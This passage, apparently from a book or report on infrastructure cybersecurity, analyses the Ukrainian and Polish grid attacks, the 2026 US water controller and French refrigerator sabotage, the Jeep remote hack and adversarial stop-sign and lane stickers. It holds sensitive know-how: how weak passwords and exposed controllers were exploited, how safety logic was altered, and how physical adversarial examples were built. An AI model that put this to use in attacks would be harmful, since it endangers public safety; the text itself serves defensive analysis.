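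The breakers and the control software worked as specified. The intruders had stolen passwords for remote access, and the systems accepted commands from any valid account. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a post-mortem by an electricity industry security centre and a training organisation, found that no malicious software had caused the outage on its own. A passage quoted in Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack* attributes the outage to manipulation of the control system itself. Better antivirus software might have stopped the intruders earlier, but it could not have identified an ordinary command to open a breaker as hostile.

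Much of the malicious software slowed repairs. The intruders disabled the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations and erased data that the companies' computers needed to start. They also scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with calls for three hours so that customers could not get through.

Staff took the control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to work the breakers by hand. This restored power within six hours. Idaho National Laboratory's earlier *CCE Case Study* (2020) says it took less than four hours, perhaps because some areas regained power sooner than others. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations by hand.

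The intruders had probably entered through fraudulent emails, the first sent in May 2014, 19 months before the outage. Idaho National Laboratory lists 48 possible warning signs from that period and thinks staff had a good chance of noticing 34. The laboratory made this estimate with hindsight, as it did its similar estimate for Petro Rabigh.

### Kyiv, December 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers cut power at Pivnichna, a substation outside Kyiv belonging to the national grid company, Ukrenergo. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* on this second attack says that parts of the city and the surrounding region lost power. Pivnichna is a transmission substation, which handles power in bulk, so the attack on this one site disconnected 200 megawatts of demand. This was more than in 2015, although fewer customers lost power. Staff again switched to manual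 operation, and the outage lasted about 75 minutes.

In 2015 attackers operated the breakers themselves through the companies' control software. In 2016 a program called Industroyer, or Crashoverride, issued the commands automatically. It could identify equipment on the network and communicate with it using four of the standard protocols that power companies use. Idaho National Laboratory warns that such a program shortens the time needed to prepare an attack and that attackers could adapt it for other companies. Automation did not prolong the blackout, because the engineers at Pivnichna could close the breakers without the computers.

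### Did the attackers want to destroy equipment?

An hour without power seemed a small return on such an elaborate program. In 2019 Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued that the blackout was only meant to be the first stage. Dragos had obtained Ukrenergo's network logs and used them to reconstruct the order of events, as reported by Greenberg (2019), in *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*:

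1. The attackers opened every breaker in the substation.
2. About an hour later, they disabled the station's computers, so staff could no longer monitor its equipment on their screens.
3. They then tried to disable four protective relays.

Slowik believes the attackers expected Ukrenergo's engineers to hurry to restore power by hand, without knowing that the relays had stopped working. A surge of current could then have damaged a transformer or a line, and possibly injured workers. Replacing large equipment might have taken months.

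The order of events is the best evidence for this. The attackers did not need to disable any relays to cause a blackout, and once the breakers were open, the relays had little to protect until the power returned. Slowik's explanation seems more likely than the alternative that the attackers wanted to further delay the repair, as they had in 2015, because a relay that stops working unnoticed does not delay anyone.

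It is much less certain that the plan could have worked. The attackers failed to disable the relays. Greenberg reports that their commands went to the wrong addresses, probably through a configuration mistake, while SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* attributes the failure to errors in the program's code. Even a successful attempt might have come too late. The attackers turned to the relays more than an hour into the outage, and the power was back after about 75 minutes, which left them perhaps 15 minutes at most.

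A disabled relay also does no damage by itself. Something else has to go wrong when the power returns, and even then backup relays or other protection might have prevented damage. Dragos acknowledges that it lacks complete information about Ukrenergo's safety systems. It declined to name the government body that supplied the logs, which makes its reconstruction hard for outsiders to check.

Attacks through a relay can destroy machinery. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands to the relay connected to it. But that test used a working relay against a running machine, so it is weak evidence of what disabling four relays would have done at Pivnichna. Siemens, which made the Pivnichna relays, had released a fix for the weakness in 2015, but many power companies had not installed it.

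### Poland, 29 December 2025

The attacks in Poland came during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, described most of them a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. It did not reveal the attack on a smaller heat and power plant until August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

| Target | What the attackers did | Effect on supply |
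|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled remote terminal units and communication devices, some operator displays and, in two cases, protective relays | Grid companies lost contact with the farms; generation continued |
| Large plant heating almost 500,000 customers | Tried to erase data on its computers | None |
| Smaller plant heating about 50,000 residents | Stopped controllers for a steam turbine and a water treatment system | Turbine stopped briefly; customers kept heat and electricity |

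At each farm, the attackers targeted the substation that connects it to the grid. The regional grid company normally monitors and controls that substation remotely, but it could do neither once the remote terminal units were broken. These units only pass on readings and commands, so the turbines and solar panels could generate electricity without them. The farms also remained connected to the grid, because a breaker that receives no command normally stays in its last position.

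The loss of protective relays in Poland is worrying even though there was no outage. The attackers at Pivnichna had tried to disable relays and failed, but those in Poland deleted files that the relays needed, which left them unable to restart. CERT Polska mentions no damage as a result, but if a short circuit had occurred at one of the Polish substations, part of its protection would have been missing.

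The farms' defences were weak in similar ways:

- Anyone on the internet could reach the devices that handled remote logins, and these asked for a password but no second proof of identity. Some had also had known security flaws, in certain cases for long periods.
- Many of the controllers and communication devices still had the passwords set by their manufacturers.
- Companies in this industry often reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many farms.
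- Some controllers could check whether a software update was genuine, but nobody had switched this check on. It had a flaw of its own that might have let the attackers through anyway.

At a few sites, the display computers had a different administrator password. The attackers had already got past the outer defences, but they failed to guess this password and left those computers undamaged.

Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* explains why small generating sites are exposed. They have tight budgets and need remote connections, and many are too small to be covered by the security rules for larger plants. Owners also tend to set them up the same way, so the same method worked at one farm after another.

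The large heat and power plant had better protection against the final stage of the attack. Suspicious activity there went back to March 2025, and the attackers had gained wide control over the office network. Antivirus software did not recognise their data-erasing program, but another security product, made by ESET, stopped it on more than 100 computers after it began changing decoy files set as a trap. The attackers tried a modified version the same day and failed again. Success might not have stopped the heating, because the program attacked ordinary computers and, according to ESET's *DynoWiper update*, had no function aimed at industrial equipment.

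### The turbine that stopped

At the smaller plant, the attackers stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the system that treated water for the process stopped at about 7 am. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the company assumed that the contractors' engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only.

CERT Polska suspected an attack because of what had happened elsewhere that day, but confirming it took more than three months. Engineers at Petro Rabigh had also mistaken the first Triton shutdown for an ordinary fault. The Polish plant had a more plausible innocent explanation, because contractors were working on the equipment. But it reported the failure anyway, so someone who knew about the other attacks could connect it to them.

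The staff began repairs at about 7:30 am, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded saved copies of the programs. This got the plant running quickly but erased logs that investigators could have used. Restoring the plant first was probably right, because the heat supply was at stake in freezing weather. Copying the logs beforehand would have been better if it had taken only minutes, but the attackers had locked the controllers.

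The attackers had reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites. The companies treated this network as secure, but its configuration let any device on it contact any other, and the plant's device still had a default password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route. Its surveys found that the same configuration is common in Poland, and it now advises plants to trust such a network no more than they trust the internet.

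### Who was responsible?

Security companies and the Polish authorities pointed to different Russian agencies. ESET attributed the data-erasing program with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, the GRU, and to the earlier Ukrainian blackouts. It based this on the program's resemblance to Sandworm's earlier tools, the way it spread and the choice of target. Dragos, with moderate confidence, named a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm.

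CERT Polska looked mainly at the servers and other devices the attackers had worked through. Most of these matched the ones used by another group, known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which is linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. CERT Polska considered the data-erasing program's resemblance to Sandworm's programs too weak to show who was responsible, but could not rule out that Sandworm had taken part. A different data-erasing program, used against a manufacturing company that day, did not help identify the attackers because a language model had probably written most of it.

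On 13 July 2026 the European Union blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for sabotaging Polish heat and power plants, in a statement titled *Cyber / Russia*. Britain also blamed Centre 16, and the Polish government welcomed the EU's announcement in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026). President Vladimir Putin had called European allegations of Russian sabotage and cyberattacks baseless, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

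Both accounts may be partly right. ESET attributes only the data-erasing part to Sandworm, and says another group may have gained the initial access and handed it over. The public case for attributing the attack to the FSB is stronger, since the infrastructure evidence covers more of the operation and several governments reached the same conclusion, though readers cannot check any intelligence those governments relied on.

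Officials also disagreed about how serious the attack was. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the system had never been at risk, while a senior minister said it had come "very close" to a blackout, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar figure, but for the number of customers who get heat from the large plant. It also found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have made the Polish grid unstable at the time. A local interruption was possible, but the published evidence does not support a near-blackout on the scale the UK government describes.

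### A British generator, July 2026

In August 2026 the British government confirmed an incident at a small-scale energy generator and said the wider energy system was never at risk. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) repeats the *Sunday Telegraph*'s report that a cyberattack in July shut the plant down for four days. Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* says the government briefed energy company chiefs on protecting their equipment. The four-day figure and the link to Iran come from the newspapers. The public accounts give too little detail to judge which defences failed.

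### Losing control without losing power

In Ukraine, the attackers used the control systems to open breakers before damaging the equipment needed for recovery. At the Polish farms, the attackers destroyed the remote terminal units and so lost the chance to use them to disconnect the farms. CERT Polska thinks the attackers' access could have let them interrupt generation. Dragos suggests they would have needed to know more about how each site was set up. They may also have cared more about causing damage than an outage.

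The equipment's place in the grid also mattered. A distribution substation may be a neighbourhood's only source of electricity, so opening its breakers can cut people off at once. If a generator stops, others can usually make up for it. This is why a small British plant could reportedly be down for four days without endangering the wider system, while a 75-minute outage at one substation left parts of Kyiv without power.

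A grid company that loses control of a wind farm cannot disconnect it remotely in an emergency, or quickly see what has happened there after a fault. The Polish farms kept supplying power partly because nothing else went badly wrong at their substations that day.

Restoring power depends on people who can work the equipment without the control system, and their number is limited. If a company has ten crews and each needs an hour to reach a substation and restore it, they can restore 50 substations in five hours, but 500 would take more than two days. Checking the protective relays before closing each breaker would add to that time, but if Slowik is right about 2016, skipping the check could turn an outage of hours into one of months.

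## Attacks on US water systems, 2026

On a Monday morning in late July 2026, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the town's water treatment plant had stopped. The town asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water and used a backup tank while crews looked for the cause. The crews restored the flow within a couple of hours by operating the pump manually, much as Ukrainian engineers had done with their circuit breakers. Officials then learned from the state that other towns had the same problem, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*.

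Attackers targeted more than 30 Minnesota water systems on 26 and 27 July, as Vicens (2026) reported in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that hackers targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Not all of the targeted systems necessarily lost service.

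### Warnings from April to August

On 7 April, federal agencies published a warning about attacks on controllers, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They updated it four days before the Minnesota attacks, and another warning followed in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Official attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Agencies warn that attackers are disrupting internet-connected controllers at water, energy and local government sites | A group affiliated with Iran |
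| 22 July | Agencies add more makes of controller and report altered safety logic | The same group |
| 26 July onwards | Attackers lock operators out of controllers at water systems in several states | None when the agencies issued their alerts |
| 19 August | Agencies warn of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers | None |

The attacks described in the first warning had been going on since at least March. The FBI thought they had increased because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. In April the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) said the effects included wiped configurations, tampering with sensors through software and disrupted operator displays. Some victims also lost money.

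The August warning concerns Siemens controllers and describes preparation for possible attacks, so it does not explain the damage in July. In the July wave, the FBI had seen attackers lock operators out of only Rockwell Automation controllers.

### Operators locked out

In July, the attackers reached internet-connected controllers, set new passwords and changed the network settings. Staff could no longer monitor the equipment, and some of it stopped working. On 30 July, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported at least seven affected states. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a later commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported at least 12.

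The harm to a utility depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Utilities reported both loss of pressure and flooding to the FBI. A single broken connection could cause either. For example, the controller at a hilltop water tank may send the tank's level to a pump station in the valley. If the readings stop arriving, the pump station may switch the pump off, and the tank slowly empties. Or it may keep following its last command to pump, and the tank overflows. The FBI and EPA did not explain how the reported cases happened.

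Low water pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated groundwater seep into cracked pipes. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, officials briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed in the middle of the night. CISA (2026) confirmed that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and to long periods of manual operation.

Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. On 28 July Minnesota's IT agency said it knew of no active requests for residents to change how they used drinking water. Braham had asked its residents to save water, but that request may have ended by then.

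CSIS credits manual controls and backup supplies with preventing severe effects such as flooding or contamination. That seems right for contamination, but the FBI and EPA had already reported flooding.

### Controllers that kept working

In its July update, the FBI said that attackers had installed an altered program on a controller at one US victim, whose industry it did not name. The program still ran the process, but it overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to the operators. The attackers also falsified data on operator displays, as Stuxnet had done.

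Suppose the water tank's controller has a rule that detects a stuck sensor, and an intruder deletes only that rule. The tank fills normally and the display is accurate until the sensor sticks, perhaps years later. The tank then overflows without an alarm.

Operators discover a lockout as soon as they try to log in, but an altered program can pass every routine check because those checks cover how the process is running, and it is running normally. To find the change, someone has to test the alarm or compare the program with a trusted copy. The tank's float switch would still prevent the overflow, but if the only high-level shutdown is in the controller's program, the intruder can remove it along with the alarm.

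At least one organisation in the July wave also found altered programs, after noticing differences between the controllers at several of its sites. The FBI and EPA did not say what the changes did. They advised utilities to check their backups too, because a backup made after the intrusion would restore the altered program. Locking a controller with its physical key, as Petro Rabigh should have done, would also protect a program an intruder had already altered, so staff need to check the program first.

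The public does not know how many controllers have altered safety logic. Such changes are hard to notice, so the known cases are probably an undercount. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported on 30 November that CyberAv3ngers, a hacker group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging safety computers. The group targeted the American and British water and energy sectors (Geller, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*).

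### Why the controllers were still exposed

Water utilities had a clear warning in November 2023, when CyberAv3ngers began breaking into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics and leaving messages that said "down with Israel". At Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. The group compromised at least 75 devices. These devices were exposed to the internet and had default passwords, according to a joint government advisory, *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023).

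Nearly three years later, attackers again found water controllers open to the internet, some with default passwords. The FBI says malicious programs of the kind installed in 2023 are still being found.

Some owners did not know that their equipment could be reached from the internet. A pump or tank outside town may have no office network, so an operator or contractor fits a cellular modem to let staff check it remotely. CISA found that these modems may be missing from a utility's records and routine security scans, and it advised even utilities with good security to check for them.

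Contractors can also repeat a weakness across many towns. The FBI and EPA found that several victims had similar network setups provided by outside companies, which may have let the attackers reuse a successful method. This might help explain how they reached more than 30 systems in one state within two days, though investigators have not publicly confirmed it. The Polish wind and solar farms had a similar problem.

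Small utilities have few people to look for such problems. Chris Hughes, one of two water and wastewater operators in Cavendish, Vermont, described himself to McLaughlin as "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, has kept remote access out of his system because securing it would take too much money, time and expertise. That is sensible where someone can easily visit the site, but it may mean a lot of driving for two people who look after a whole town's pipes and pumps.

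Old equipment is also part of the problem. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for Waco, Texas, points out that the manufacturer has to certify each software fix, that installing it may mean taking the plant offline, and that sometimes no fix exists. But the July attackers relied mainly on open connections and weak passwords. Taking even a 20-year-old controller off the internet protects it from this kind of attack.

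### Who attacked the water systems?

US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, several officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But by 12 August the government had not officially blamed anyone. President Donald Trump had blamed Democratic officials in Minnesota, and the state's governor, Tim Walz, immediately rejected the accusation.

It is unclear whether the July incidents were all one operation. The security company LevelBlue (2026) recommended treating them only as possibly connected. McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that CyberAv3ngers had not claimed responsibility, while CSIS says that it did. The group may have made the claim after McLaughlin wrote. Such a claim would be weak evidence, because the group had falsely claimed earlier attacks on Israeli infrastructure.

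The evidence against Iran is the intelligence assessment and the attacks' resemblance to earlier attacks on controllers. CSIS considers Iran the likely culprit but says its leaders may not have ordered the attacks, since the war had damaged their communications and mid-ranking operators may have acted alone. It considers the attacks opportunistic and thinks one of their main aims was to cause fear. The choice of targets supports this view, since Braham has little strategic value but its controller was easy to reach.

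### AI-generated scripts

On 19 August several agencies published the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which describes unidentified attackers using AI to write scripts that could read and change data on Siemens controllers while passing for ordinary monitoring software. The main targets were water, energy, manufacturing, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The targeted Siemens models included safety controllers.

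The agencies judged that the attackers were probably gathering information, testing their tools and preparing for later disruption. They reported no resulting damage. They also did not attribute the activity to anyone (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). The FBI's July update had listed Siemens among the makes targeted by the Iran-affiliated group, so the same people may be involved, but the agencies did not make that connection.

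The NSA says that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". The claim is plausible, but attackers needed little expertise in July, when some controllers still had default passwords.

AI could make more difference to attacks on safety logic. An intruder who wants to remove a shutdown rule without disturbing the process has to understand that particular controller's program. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant, and Triton's made a mistake that shut down the refinery. An AI system that can explain an unfamiliar program might save an attacker much of that work. It could also help a small utility check whether someone has altered its controller's program. Researchers at Vanderbilt University and their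 partners are training AI agents to defend water systems in real time, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

### Mandatory standards and funding

Since 2018, federal law has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess risks, including those to their computers. The law does not cover Braham, which is too small. In March 2023 EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states challenged this in court, with support from two industry associations, including the American Water Works Association. EPA withdrew the instruction in October 2023, the month before the attack on Aliquippa.

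The July attacks revived the dispute. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that support grew for stricter oversight and more money. The American Water Works Association wrote to Congress asking for more federal funding. In April, the EPA had argued that utilities can often improve their security by changing procedures, without buying expensive equipment, so even those with limited technical resources can do much more.

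EPA is right about the most basic measures, since a new password costs nothing and a utility can disconnect a modem in minutes once it has found it. But someone has to find the modem, arrange a safer way to connect to the site and check the controller's program. Robert Lee, who heads Dragos, suggested that politicians might have to ask people to pay 15 cents more on their water bill. If that means 15 cents a month, a town with 700 households would raise $1,260 a year, which would not pay for much of a specialist's time. Lee was making a political point rather than costing a programme, but at that rate small towns would need to share specialists or get outside money.

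California's emergency services office told McLaughlin that cuts to the national cybersecurity workforce had weakened the federal technical support and intelligence that utilities depend on. Volunteers have helped some rural systems through Project Franklin, but Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official who works on the project, said philanthropy could not pay for such work forever.

Voluntary advice has not been enough, since attackers could exploit default passwords in 2026 much as they had in 2023. A short mandatory standard that banned default passwords and direct internet connections would address the weaknesses attackers used in July. It would work best if it also applied to manufacturers and contractors. A controller that will not run until someone changes its password protects Braham without requiring the town to hire anyone. The FBI and its partners already urge manufacturers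 to ship products with safer default settings, but compliance is voluntary.

Greig reported that several proposals for improving water security had been made by 19 August. Congress does not appear to have passed a mandatory cybersecurity standard for water systems by early December 2026.

### Refrigerators in France

A refrigerator runs on a control loop much like the water tank's, with a thermometer instead of a level sensor. In October 2026 attackers sabotaged refrigeration at about 700 French grocery stores. Their victims also included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing cooperatives. French authorities reported extensive food losses and at least 15 fires (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). The same attackers moderately disrupted several small hydroelectric plants.

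On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for a cyberattack that heated supermarket refrigerators. The FBI treats Shahid Kaveh as another name for CyberAv3ngers. France summoned the Iranian ambassador and said it would seek European sanctions, according to Associated Press' *France Blames Iran for a Cyberattack That Heated Supermarket Refrigerators* (2026). It also requested international arrest warrants, according to Poireault's *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (2026).

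The fires were arguably more dangerous than any effect officials have confirmed at American water systems. Shops may also have fewer backups. Braham had a backup tank and a pump that crews could run by hand, whereas a shop whose freezer warms up has only hours to repair it or move the food. One shop can call a technician or borrow space from a neighbour, but this is much harder when hundreds of shops need the same help at once.

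## Attacks on cars: remote hacking and altered road signs

Many cars now have an internet connection, as the water controllers and refrigerators did. In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, interfered with a Jeep Cherokee through its connection from miles away while it was on a highway in St. Louis, Missouri. The driver was Andy Greenberg, the *Wired* journalist who later reported on the Pivnichna blackout. He had agreed to the experiment but did not know what the researchers would do to the car.

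### The Jeep demonstration

The researchers began by blasting the air vents and the stereo, then ran the wipers and washer fluid. The Jeep lost power during the drive, at 70 mph (113 km/h) according to KPBS (2015). PBS News Hour reported that the researchers had killed the engine, though Greenberg, who was driving, said in the same broadcast that they had cut the transmission. The road there had no hard shoulder, so he came to a halt with lorries going past. The researchers also disabled the brakes while he was parking in front of a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only at low speed in reverse.

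They got in through Uconnect, the unit that ran the car's entertainment and navigation and had its own cellular connection. In a modern car, dozens of small computers exchange messages over shared networks. The Jeep had one network mainly for comfort equipment such as heated seats, and another for the engine, brakes and steering. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, explain that the entertainment unit was connected to both. Taking over the unit did not immediately let them send messages on either network. That took several more steps, after which nothing in the car's layout kept their messages from reaching the brakes or steering.

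Computers on such networks have typically acted on any correctly formed message without checking which device sent it. The Ukrainian power companies' control systems had a similar weakness, because they accepted commands from any valid account. Valasek and Miller point out that new features make new attacks possible. The Jeep's steering was vulnerable only because its electronics could already turn the wheel to park the car or correct its position in a lane.

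The industry had received several warnings. In 2010 university researchers stopped a car's engine and affected its braking by sending messages on its internal network. Critics replied that anyone with that much access could simply cut a cable. A year later the same groups repeated the attack remotely, but did not name the car. Miller and Valasek then took control of a Toyota and a Ford using laptops plugged into the cars. Toyota replied that the industry's focus was on preventing remote hacking, and said it believed its own systems were "robust and secure". The two researchers chose the Jeep after comparing the designs of many models, because it seemed to have few barriers to an attack.

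### The recall of 1.4 million vehicles

Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's manufacturer, had known about the weakness for 18 months, according to a chronology that its American company, FCA US (2015), gave to NHTSA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside company's security test finds that the unit accepts commands from strangers |
| July 2014 | Improved units go into new cars |
| 16 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler releases a software update for cars already on the road |
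| 21 July 2015 | *Wired* publishes Greenberg's article; NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 22 to 23 July 2015 | The mobile phone company Sprint blocks the route the researchers had used |
| 23 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler files the recall |

New cars therefore got the first improvements a year before existing owners were offered anything. A week before the recall, Fiat Chrysler had planned only to offer a free update and write to the owners. It never accepted that the weakness was a safety defect. FCA US argues in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) that exploiting the weakness took extensive technical knowledge, a long time and physical access to a vehicle. Valasek and Miller write that their attack needed no physical contact with the victim's car. Both are accurate, because the researchers needed a Jeep of their own to study but could then reach other people's cars anywhere in the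 United States.

Sprint's change protected cars without any action by their owners. Attacks were still possible only from within about 30 metres, and Fiat Chrysler estimated that these threatened just the 3% of owners who paid for a Wi-Fi hotspot. The full remedy took much longer because Fiat Chrysler sent owners the update on a USB drive by post. About three-quarters of the cars had received it by April 2016, and nearly 99% by July 2017, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

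Tesla and Waymo now send most of their fixes over the air, which would have shortened that wait. An intruder can also try to use the same connection, so the manufacturer has to make sure a car accepts only genuine updates.

### Cybersecurity rules for new cars

The main international rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It requires manufacturers to get approval for both the car's cybersecurity and the way the company manages cybersecurity. It has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles sold in the European Union since July 2024, according to *New 2024 cybersecurity regulations for vehicles*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Manufacturers must assess the risks to the whole vehicle, including parts from suppliers, and plan how to detect and respond to attacks. A companion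 rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates.

Most vehicle rules set a test that the car has to pass, but these two work largely by audit, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains. The agency, which approves vehicles in Britain, examines the manufacturer's management systems and interviews its staff. Auditing seems sensible for a threat that changes every year, though a company can have good procedures and still sell a car with a serious flaw. The Jeep case suggests that procedures matter a good deal. Fiat Chrysler had commissioned a security test that found the problem, but the company was slow to repair the cars it had already sold.

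Regulation 155 does not help the owners of most older cars. Some special vehicles also have longer to comply, and the Vehicle Certification Agency gives a European date of July 2029 for new completed ambulances, motor caravans and armoured vehicles. Regulators are still fixing gaps in the rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a 2024 amendment with better explanations of spoofing, in which an attacker imitates a genuine signal or message. Its page *UN R155* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal on vehicles that another company converts after they leave the factory. A conversion can add equipment and connections that the original manufacturer never assessed.

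The United States has not signed up to the regulation and does not recognise UN approvals, Automotive World reports. On the day Greenberg's article appeared, two senators introduced a bill to require that cars sold in the country be protected against digital attacks, but it never became law. Manufacturers that sell the same model in Europe may build in the protection anyway. Carmakers have also hired some of their critics. Miller and Valasek (2025) were both working for General Motors by August 2025, when they looked back on their work at a security conference in *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*.

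### Adversarial examples

An attacker can also change what a car's cameras see without tampering with its software. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning system gives the wrong output. The attacker deliberately searches for a change that will cause the kind of error that Uber's software in Tempe made by accident when it misclassified Elaine Herzberg.

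Let x be an image, stored as a list of pixel values, and let f(x) be the label that a neural network gives it. The attacker wants the network to give a wrong label y* instead, and looks for the smallest change δ that achieves this:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = y*

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for example the total difference across all the pixels. If any error is enough, the condition becomes f(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label.

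The change can be too small for people to notice. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, reproduces a well-known example from 2014. A network was 57.7% confident that a picture showed a panda. After researchers added faint noise, the picture looked the same to a person, but the network was 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon.

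That works on a computer, where the attacker can set every pixel. On a road, the attacker can change the sign but not the trees behind it. The camera's distance and angle to the sign also change as the car moves, the light varies, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. The camera may also fail to pick up changes that are too faint for a person to notice.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues looked for a change that would still work under these conditions. They searched for a single pattern that worked on average across many images of a stop sign, rather than fitting δ to one image. Some of the images were photographs taken from different distances and angles, and others were altered by computer. They confined the pattern to part of the sign and favoured colours that a printer could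 produce. The result was a few black and white stickers that looked like graffiti.

In the laboratory test, the network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 images. For the road test, the researchers filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame. The network gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of those frames. Against a second network, a similar set of stickers succeeded in 80% of the laboratory images and 87.5% of the road-test frames.

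No car read the sign or reacted to it. The researchers had trained both networks themselves, had full access to them, and cropped each image by hand to show only the sign. When they cropped the images partly at random, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%. The first network's confidence in the false label was below 50% in four of the 15 laboratory images, all four taken within 10 feet (3 m) of the sign, so software that ignored low-confidence readings would have rejected them.

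Cropping matters because a car's software has to find the sign before it can read it. A detector searches a whole scene for objects, while the networks in the sticker study only had to label a picture of a sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed the danger on these grounds. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector as well.

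### Stickers on the road

In research published in 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab tested a real Tesla, first trying to make Autopilot miss a lane line. Putting patches around the line worked, but the patches were so conspicuous that a driver would probably have noticed them. The researchers concluded that Autopilot's lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly hidden lines.

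Tencent Keen Security Lab then tried the opposite, which was to make the car detect a lane line that did not exist. A system that has learned to recognise a line from fragments might also detect one when the fragments are not part of a line. The team put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction, and the car, which was steering itself, followed them as a continuation of its lane line and headed into the oncoming lane. The lab does not report how many times it tried this or how often it worked, so the test shows that the error was possible but not how likely it was.

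According to the lab, the car chose its path using only the camera's lane recognition. A rule against following a line into an oncoming lane would have caught the error, whether the false line came from an attacker or from a badly repaired road. Leveson's method is designed to find missing constraints like this one.

Tencent Keen Security Lab reports that Tesla called the test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. An attentive driver would probably have had time to brake at a junction. But in the Mountain View crash a year earlier, Autopilot left its lane with no attacker involved, and the driver did not correct it.

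The lab also broke into Autopilot's computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad, even when the driver had not switched Autopilot on. Tesla said it had fixed the main weakness in 2017 and made further security changes in 2018, before the lab reported this work to the company. Control over the steering is much more dangerous than a false lane line, because an attacker can use it at any moment and on any road.

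### Tests on production cars

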